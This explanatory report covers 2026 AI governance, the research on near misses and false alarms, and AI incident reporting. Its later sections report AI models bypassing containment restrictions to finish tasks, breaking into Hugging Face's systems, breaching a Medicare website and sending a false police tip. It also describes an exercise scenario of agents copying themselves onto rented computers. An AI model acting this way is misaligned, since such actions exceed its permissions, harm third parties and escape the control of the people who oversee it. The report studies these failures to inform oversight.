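| United Kingdom | ChatGPT | Binding law on frontier models | None after 4 years |
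| United States | Mythos Preview | Presidential order on voluntary testing, June 2026 | 2 months |

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. The proposal classified AI mainly by its use, so software that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk. This was a poor fit for a model with many uses, which could rank applicants, write malware and plan a holiday. National governments had started drafting provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out, but the European Parliament added much more extensive duties in June 2023. Negotiators agreed on the final text that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

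*Technology Pacing Problem*, a set of notes on regulating fast-moving technologies, uses these late amendments as an example of law falling behind. They are also one of the better examples of a government learning from deployment. ChatGPT was released while legislators were still working on the bill, and they changed it in response. If the EU had finished two years earlier, it would have had to amend a new law or leave an obvious gap in it. One important part of the final Act is also fairly easy to update. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk and so needs additional testing and incident reporting, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new Act.

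The rules for high-risk uses have taken much longer. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date is six years and eight months after the original proposal. The Commission argued for a delay because the technical standards that would help companies comply weren't ready, and because it wanted to reduce costs for business. It's reasonable to delay rules that companies don't yet know how to follow. But the delay was not a case of calibration either, because the Commission had not found that automated hiring or credit decisions were safer than it had feared.

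A US president can respond to new evidence much faster than a parliament can, but the next president can cancel that response just as quickly. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued on October 30, 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Gao's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), a Chinese account of American policy, describes a further year of deregulation, including a December 2025 order that sought to discourage state AI laws, possibly by using federal funding as leverage.

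California's law took longer to pass but may also last longer. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's governor signed a comparable law that December. Both laws could lose much of their force under a bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Justice Department has also intervened in a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

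OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. Gao reports that Lehane of OpenAI considers a patchwork of state laws hard to enforce and thinks it uses up money that could go to safety research. Anthropic opposes overriding the state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. Anthropic's position seems safer while Congress has passed nothing. Collingridge wanted decentralised decisions partly so that people could compare results, and a few states with different rules would let them do that. But Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a draft bill would give the federal government the power to block unsafe models. If it passed, losing the state laws might be worthwhile.

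Britain began by investing in knowledge about AI, opening its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Gao mentions a 2026 report in which the institute warned of unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks by leading models. In July 2024, the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it hasn't introduced any. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI in a statement on November 30, 2026, headed *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September.

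This order is defensible because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British law alone would have limited influence on them. But although the government has become much better informed over four years of watching AI improve, no British law on frontier models would let its institute stop the release of a model it considered too dangerous.

### Improvisation in Washington

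The American government acted quickly on Mythos Preview. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and it could also work out how to exploit them. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* recounts that President Trump first pulled a planned order on AI and cybersecurity over concerns about American competitiveness. An early draft would have given the government access to new models up to 90 days before release, and the final version reduced this to 30.

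The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on June 2, sets out how officials get early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency uses a secret test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the company can choose to let officials examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the officials to select those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

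Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two newer Anthropic models. Brennan Center (2026) calls this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply. Two days later, executives and experts, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government in a letter to reverse the decision, and security experts argued that the decision would help America's adversaries, according to UNB. On June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI received clearance for a wide launch in early July.

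The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the voluntary programme is voluntary in name only. The Center is a frequent critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best product has good reason to agree to whatever officials request.

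Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the confusion on earlier neglect. "Because there has been some dismissiveness of the risks, there's been no preparatory work," Khan told Politico, according to PYMNTS, and the government had not hired the experts it needed. His complaint is partly partisan and goes too far, since the Commerce Department had kept an AI testing centre that the Biden administration founded. But it is consistent with Gao's report that in August the White House had still not put any one department or official in charge, and that three senior officials were leading the work together.

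If Khan is right, officials who stop paying attention may overreact when something finally alarms them, because they have no trained staff to judge how serious it is and no procedure between doing nothing and taking a model away from everyone. This differs from complacency in code review, where an inattentive reviewer misses errors. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have imposed the export controls. They may have been justified, but outsiders can't tell because the government hasn't published a standard to judge them by.

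*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing framework met its August 1 deadline but that the White House wouldn't disclose its contents. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. State regulators and hospitals can't learn from it while it is secret. Officials have a good reason to hide the tests themselves, since developers could otherwise train models to pass them. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a simpler measure, such as computing power, that would tell companies whether to expect a review.

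Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework also leaves out open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models improve security, and they do let more defenders inspect and adapt their tools. But if two models were equally good at hacking, it would make more sense to examine the open one first, because nobody can withdraw it once it is released.

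### Did defenders use their head start?

Software security is a good test of whether institutions can use extra time, because the task is fairly clear. People need to find and fix the flaws in important software, then get everyone to install the fixes before attackers have equally good tools.

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to provide this time by withholding Mythos Preview from the public and giving it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was an adaptation buffer of the kind Helen Toner had described. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review by the research group Epoch AI, supports at least part of Anthropic's case. It found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The period of restricted access was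 short, as Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on June 9. Fable 5 is a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if people can't repair them faster. Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program can check and repair 40 flaws a week, and an AI system starts reporting 100. After ten weeks, they have a list of 600 unrepaired flaws, which attackers would have reason to steal. Washington's June order addressed this problem sensibly. It gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse, in voluntary cooperation with industry, to confirm reported flaws, decide which to repair first and coordinate the distribution of the repairs.

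In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Sabin (2026) notes in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that attackers had recently targeted American water systems with a script that AI had apparently written. Sabin adds that the companies made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments.

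OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* attributes much of the danger to old bugs, weak passwords and other weak authentication, unpatched software, and security teams that have long been underfunded. This counts against the view that institutions mainly need more experience. Hospitals and water companies could have learned from decades of ordinary hacking, well before Mythos Preview, that unpatched software is dangerous. Many lacked staff and money, which another year of watching AI improve won't provide.

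On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before websites could install the patches. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the patches came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

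The outcome could easily have been worse. Defenders had the skill and attention to find the flaws, apparently before any attacker did, and some large organisations were willing to disrupt their own services as a precaution. Project Glasswing deserves little credit for the discovery, since the researchers used other companies' models. It is also worrying that a secret leaked when so many websites depended on it, and that two critical flaws remained in some of the world's most common software six months after the urgent work began.

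The number of attacks is a poor measure of whether defenders used their time well, because attackers may just have been slow. The companies' letter suggests better measures: how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether the repairs work. After the PHP emergency, for example, researchers could scan a random sample of websites to find what share had installed the repair after one day, one week and one month. If small hospitals took three weeks and banks took a day, governments would know to help the hospitals. Repeating the scan after the next emergency would show whether organisations had become faster at installing repairs.

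### What official audits and exercises found

Auditors had found weak preparation well before the emergencies of 2026. Biden's 2023 order told federal agencies to assess how AI could endanger critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 17 of the resulting assessments in a December 2024 report on the Department of Homeland Security's guidance. All 17 identified possible uses of AI in the sector, but none fully evaluated the level of risk, because they didn't combine an event's potential harm with its likelihood.

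That is a basic omission. If an agency listed 50 ways AI could interfere with a water supply but didn't estimate how likely or severe each one was, a manager with enough money to prevent five would have little idea which to choose. The agencies had only 90 days for their first assessments and little experience with AI failures, so some vagueness was understandable. The auditors partly blamed the department's guidance, which the department agreed to improve.

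Britain's National Audit Office examined the government's computer security in *Government cyber resilience*, published in January 2025. Independent assessors had tested 58 critical systems and found significant gaps in their protection. Departments were using at least 228 outdated systems, and the government didn't know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three of its cybersecurity jobs was vacant or filled by temporary staff. The audit wasn't mainly about AI, but AI-assisted attackers would be trying to enter these same systems, and the same cybersecurity workforce would have to respond.

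In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 AI experts for a four-hour simulation of an attack involving AI. It held a second exercise that autumn and used both to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government should share information about such incidents. The guide is voluntary and mainly covers attacks on or through AI systems. It doesn't settle who could order a company to shut down an AI agent acting on its own.

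Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, argued after the containment failures of 2026 that voluntary reports from AI companies had proved insufficient. Arnold wanted mandatory reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and clear government powers to respond before the next one. An exercise to test readiness might begin with a message on a Saturday night that a company's agents have copied themselves onto rented computers in two countries. The organisers would time how long it took to reach someone who understood the message, and then someone with the legal authority to order the computers shut down, and they would learn whether anyone had that authority.

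Even a good exercise achieves little if nobody acts on the results. In 2016 Britain rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans couldn't cope with one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) found that by June 2020, several months into the pandemic, the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations.

### What South Korea changed after MERS

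South Korea did much better at turning experience into capacity. In May 2015 a traveller brought home Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, and visited several hospitals before doctors identified it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Testing was too slow, and for more than two weeks the government refused to name the hospitals where people were catching the disease, so patients kept going to them.

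The government changed the law while the outbreak was still fresh in people's minds. From 2015, health officials could collect phone locations and card payments to trace an infected person's contacts, and had to publish information the public needed to avoid infection. In 2016 the government created a procedure for approving new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. It also raised the rank of its disease control agency and trained more investigators.

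The agency kept practising. In December 2019, as Reuters reported the following March, its experts rehearsed a scenario in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. The exercise led them to work out how they would test for a new coronavirus. South Korea confirmed its first case of COVID-19 about five weeks after the exercise. On January 27, 2020, when the country had only four known cases, officials met representatives of about 20 medical companies at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop tests, promising rapid approval. They approved the first test on February 4. By the middle of March the country had tested over 290,000 people, while the United States, with more than six times the population, had tested about 60,000.

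American law also allowed emergency approval of tests. But the government's first test was faulty, and the approval rules initially discouraged other laboratories from using theirs, so the legal power alone can't explain South Korea's success. Its officials had written the procedure after a specific failure, knew which companies to call, and had recently rehearsed a similar emergency.

The reforms reduced patients' privacy. Early in the pandemic, local authorities published such detailed accounts of patients' movements that neighbours could sometimes identify them. After the country's human rights commission objected, the government told authorities to release less. Narrowing this existing power was easier than designing a new one during a crisis.

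South Korea could also reuse much of what it had built for MERS without major changes, because MERS and COVID-19 are both caused by coronaviruses. People preparing for advanced AI may not have that advantage, since a later system might fail in ways that earlier ones never did. But South Korea's emergency procedure didn't depend on knowing which virus would come next, and governments could write similarly general rules for AI. A law could state in advance who may restrict a dangerous model, what evidence they need, how long the restriction lasts, and how the company can appeal. American officials had no such procedure in June 2026, so they used export controls, which Congress had created to keep sensitive technology away from foreign countries.

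## Do near misses and false alarms change behaviour?

South Korea rewrote its emergency rules after an outbreak that killed 38 people. The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 did far less damage, and most were closer to near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A near miss gives people a chance to fix a problem before it causes that harm, but they may also conclude that there is no problem. Experiments suggest that this reaction is common.

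### Lucky escapes in experiments

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have led much of this research. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. In one version the mission went smoothly, in another a fault nearly ended it but the spacecraft happened to be facing the right way, and in a third the same fault ended it. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

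The hurricane studies tested whether a lucky escape also changes what people do next. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked participants how much insurance they would buy against a hypothetical flood risk, and told some of them about an earlier near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that those told about the near miss chose less insurance, and sometimes none, and that specialists in risk and natural disasters did the same as the general public. In a second study, people who had escaped a hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate from the next one. The effect remained strong when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

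It can be right to relax after a near miss, but usually only slightly. A few storms without damage, like the shuttle flights before Challenger, are weak evidence of whether the official risk estimate is right, so they are a poor reason to cancel insurance.

People don't always relax after a near miss. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as a disaster they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose a storm weakens just before it reaches a town. A resident who finds the house intact may conclude that it can withstand storms. A neighbour who finds a fallen tree where they normally park was equally lucky, but is more likely to have the other trees cut back.

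Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) compared the two readings directly. Some participants facing a hurricane threat knew of no earlier near miss, some knew of a harmless one, and some knew of one with obvious signs of harm. Those who knew of a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. They felt more optimistic, but their general willingness to take risks hadn't changed. Dillon thinks that near misses mainly affect how dangerous a hazard feels, rather than how likely people think it is. If so, repeating the probability to people who have had a lucky escape won't help much, and describing what nearly happened to them would work better.

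### Near misses outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments risked nothing, so evidence from real hazards matters more. In 2019 Hurricane Dorian threatened Florida but missed it. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone areas during the five days of the threat. When they surveyed 255 of them again some months later, worry about flooding had fallen. This is weak evidence that the near miss made people complacent, because anyone would worry less once a hurricane has gone. To show complacency, the researchers would have needed to know how worried the same people were before Dorian formed.

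A study of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California gives better support. Residents who suffered little damage in the main shock tended to assume that later threats would also do them little harm, according to a summary in *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* (2026).

Drivers seem to react in the opposite way. Shum and Xin (2022), in *Time-Varying Risk Aversion*, used a phone app that recorded how people drove, and found that they became more careful after a near miss. In the preferred estimate, drivers travelled about 13 kilometres less and cut their highway use by 43%. Dillon's distinction may explain the difference, since a driver who has narrowly missed a lorry can hardly avoid imagining the collision.

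A near miss alone is seldom enough to change an organisation, because the people who see it are seldom the ones who can change the rules. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that they learned from near misses only when the event fell into a recognised category and people knew that category had caused accidents before. This weakens the hope that early AI systems will give useful warnings, because an entirely new kind of failure meets neither condition.

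### What nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, but operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It reported that after years of operation with no evidence of harm to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". It thought this attitude helped explain why people had not taken steps that could have prevented the accident. The commission wanted the industry to regard nuclear power as inherently dangerous and to keep asking whether its safeguards were good enough.

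One of the missed steps followed a near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut off emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, the operators found the open valve in time, and nothing serious happened. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the fuel, and asked them to send operators clearer instructions. The company still hadn't sent them when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, which was running at nearly full power.

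This is close to what critics of gradual deployment fear. A milder version of the accident had already happened, doing almost no harm and revealing the fault, as supporters of gradual deployment would hope. At least one engineer understood the fault, but the operators never learned the lesson, and managers had little reason to hurry because the public record was clean.

### How pilots report their mistakes

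The airline industry had learned a similar lesson a few years earlier. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misread the approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at TWA. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction on the same approach and flew into the hill, and all 92 people on board were killed.

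The government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, Gabriel Accascina describes using the system after flying into restricted airspace when another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. The report went to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish anyone. NASA kept the pilot's identity confidential, and prompt reporting brought limited immunity for an accidental violation. Every pilot can read the lessons from these reports, though the individual reports stay confidential.

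Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call this the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They reviewed nine dangerous industries and found that few reporting systems try both to learn from mistakes and to hold people responsible for them. People won't volunteer the details of an error to an agency that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need a separate system for each.

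Near misses are useful partly because they are much more common than accidents. Suppose one flight in 10,000 has a certain kind of near miss, and slightly worse luck produces one crash for every 500 of them. An airline with 200,000 flights a year should expect 20 of these near misses a year and a crash every 25 years. If a new procedure doubles the danger, the airline could notice the rise to 40 near misses within a year or two, but its accident record would probably not reveal the increase for a decade.

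Counts of near misses can mislead if they don't account for how many chances there were for one to occur. In one month, monitoring equipment at four American airports recorded how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 cases and Memphis had 5, but Atlanta also had 15 times as many encounters between aircraft. The rate was therefore about one in 12,000 encounters at Atlanta and about one in 3,300 at Memphis. A list of AI incidents can mislead in the same way if nobody records how many tasks the agents performed.

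UND's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million. That low risk can't all be due to confidential reporting, since aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. The comparison with AI is also limited because, as a commenter on Accascina's article pointed out, air traffic controllers can see a plane go off course even if the pilot says nothing, but outsiders usually can't see what an AI company's agents are doing.

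### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Someone who tries to learn from every near miss will raise a lot of false alarms, and each one could make the next warning less effective. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test of this because about three-quarters of them are false.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report protecting themselves, even though their own estimates of the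 false-alarm rate didn't match the county's record.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether people took shelter. If anything, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

Hurricanes also provide some reassuring evidence. In 1996 some South Carolina residents evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened them later that season. Dow and Cutter (1998), whose study Dillon summarises, found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave for Fran.

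The casualty figures deserve more weight than the surveys, because people can misremember or exaggerate what they did. But areas with many false alarms may also have weaker homes or tornadoes that are harder to forecast, and researchers can't adjust for every such difference. False alarms probably do some harm, though much less than in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Most people seem to understand that an honest forecaster can be wrong.

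After false alarms, people may be less willing to keep acting on warnings about AI than on tornado warnings. Taking shelter from a tornado takes half an hour, while a company that halted a project for two weeks at every alarm, with three in four of them false, would lose six weeks to false alarms for each real one. A tornado warning also expires within about an hour, and then everyone knows whether it was right. People still disagree about whether OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 was a false alarm, and a warning about systems that don't exist yet may stay unresolved for much longer.

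### Would anyone recognise the alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people shouldn't expect a clear signal that AGI is close. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat in the room and ignored the smoke, only 10% of the students reported it.

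Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is fairly weak evidence of a fire, weaker than smoke coming under a door. An alarm gets people to leave because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no equivalent. Experts would keep disagreeing about how near it was, and people waiting for a sign that it was acceptable to worry would still be waiting when it arrived. He also pointed out that inventors can be badly wrong about their own work. Wilbur Wright reportedly said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for another fifty years, but he flew two years later.

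Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that this gives alarms too much importance, because people often start to act on a danger as evidence and discussion build up, without any single event that makes acting acceptable. This seems right about many slow dangers, such as smoking, but action on smoking took decades.

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that even an unmistakable AI failure, short of catastrophe, would make governments act sensibly. His main evidence was COVID-19, which had killed millions. Whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, the pandemic showed how much damage an engineered one could do. Yet governments had not made even the simple reform of ending their funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Soares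 saw little reason to expect a better response to a smaller disaster involving AI.

The history of that research partly contradicts him. In 2014, after American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. Nobody had died, so near misses were enough to prompt action. However, the government lifted the pause in 2017 and didn't order another broad one until May 2025, about five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began. So a warning can lead to a real restriction, but it may be temporary or come very late.

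COVID-19 was also an unusually ambiguous warning about laboratories, because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from. When an AI company admits what its models did, it is harder for people to deny that the warning was about AI.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. People could read this near miss as reassuring or alarming. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police, so ordinary security had worked. But OpenAI did not connect the activity with its own tests until days later, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

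Sam Altman seems to have interpreted the incident in the second way. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. Based on Dillon's research, someone who reacted this way would be expected to become more cautious.

On July 28, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter. By August 2, it had 1,324 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

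The letter asked the American government to back international work on the rules and technology that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it didn't ask anyone to slow down. The signatories feared that AI could speed up its own development until nobody could understand or control the results, and that no company or country would hold back alone.

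Critics thought this was too convenient. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". Others asked why China would wait, and some suspected large companies of trying to keep out smaller ones. Soares called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. He objected especially to its suggestion that security measures and oversight could deal with machines that improve themselves, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

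The letter still looks something like the alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never come. An employee who privately worried about the pace of AI could now see more than a thousand colleagues and several bosses saying so in public. But the alarm was about losing control of development, and it didn't settle Yudkowsky's question of how far away AGI is. By one count on the first evening, only 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind had signed, though many of the others may never have seen the letter.

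The break-in doesn't fully explain the letter either. In early June, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause AI, after reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. OpenAI helped with the letter's wording, and organising so many people at rival companies would be hard to do in a week. The incident probably made more of them willing to sign a letter that someone would have written anyway. It also didn't stop companies from campaigning for open-weight models. Three days after the disclosure, Microsoft and other companies published a letter supporting such models that eventually had 235 corporate signatories, including OpenAI.

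The wider public reacted less. Americans were about as likely in September as in March to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

### What became binding?

On September 3, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California went further than the employees had. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they said the recent incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all" and asked the companies to immediately negotiate a shared framework for pacing development, which outside parties could verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but didn't see the framework as a substitute for government action.

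The main official responses came in the autumn. The table draws on *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

| 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | Six AI companies sign a White House accord that promises four layers of controls and audits | The companies' own commitment |
| Early October | A White House task force says developers must disclose incidents immediately | No clear federal law behind it |
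| October | The EU's AI Office investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident | Existing EU law |
| Mid-October | Three US agencies publish practices for handling incidents in training and testing | Voluntary |

The European investigation comes closest to binding action. OpenAI had reported the break-in to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient. The AI Act allows large fines, but it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. The European Commission also counts cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance.

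At the end of November, no US federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents. California's law does require reports, but officials there said the Hugging Face incident fell below its threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, which is faster than California requires, but they will use essentially the same definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known breakouts has clearly met that definition.

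On the evidence up to December, Soares was wrong that a warning shot would change little about what people in the industry say, but mostly right that it would change little about what anyone is required to do. Nothing in the table requires a company to develop AI more slowly, and most of it concerns how companies control and report the incidents they have. However, four months is a short time for legislation, and South Korea's reforms followed an outbreak with many deaths.

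Better reporting could still help, as it did in aviation. The American agencies' voluntary guidance defines a "control near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an agent getting past its operator's controls, and sets up channels for reporting one to the government. Under the guidance, companies would also preserve the evidence and work out the cause. Over time, this could give the industry recognised categories of incident, which airlines needed before they could learn from theirs. GovAI wants such reports to be mandatory, with independent investigations of serious cases and some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

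That protection would be harder to justify for an AI company than for a pilot. A pilot who drifts into the wrong airspace has usually made an honest mistake and risks their own life with everyone else's. A company may have saved money by skipping a precaution, and immunity could let it avoid paying the people it harmed. But Hoefer points out that without some protection, a candid account of what engineers knew could become evidence against their employer. A government could send the full account to an agency with no power to punish, as aviation does, while still letting victims sue and regulators gather their own evidence.

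Meanwhile, companies have been reporting more voluntarily. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI published a reporting framework in September and disclosed six more incidents. But OpenAI had waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

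A reporting deadline also has no effect until the company notices the incident. In July, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic discovered this in late September, and the police found out in early October. A 72-hour deadline that started when Anthropic discovered the tip could have shortened only the last few days of that delay. The police would still have had a false tip for about two months without knowing that an AI model had sent it.

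## Do today's failures show how later systems will fail?

Reporting a failure quickly helps people prepare for later systems only if those systems fail in similar ways. Some failures do recur from one model to the next, and companies have learned to test for them. But experience may not carry over, for three reasons. New abilities can cause failures that weaker models couldn't have. Longer tasks with less supervision can reveal behaviour that doesn't show up in short ones. And the public uses weaker models than the companies have, so its experience can be out of date even when the companies' is not.

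### What long tasks exposed

New abilities and longer tasks both contributed to the internal pause that OpenAI described in July 2026. The long-running model involved had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited use by staff, it sometimes bypassed containment restrictions to finish its task. OpenAI said earlier models would stop at such restrictions and return to the user.

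OpenAI's account suggests that the earlier models stopped at the restrictions at least partly because they lacked the skill or persistence to continue. If so, observers could have mistaken these limits for respect for the restrictions, and the models' good record was weak evidence of how a more capable one would behave.

A model is more likely to fail during a longer task even if it behaves no worse at each step. Suppose it has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing something unacceptable at each step. It will do so at least once in about 2% of 20-step tasks but 86% of 2,000-step tasks. If its developer tests it on 50 of the short tasks, there is a 37% chance that nothing will go wrong. Real models may do worse than this, because OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Checks on single actions also become less useful in longer tasks, since each step can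 look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

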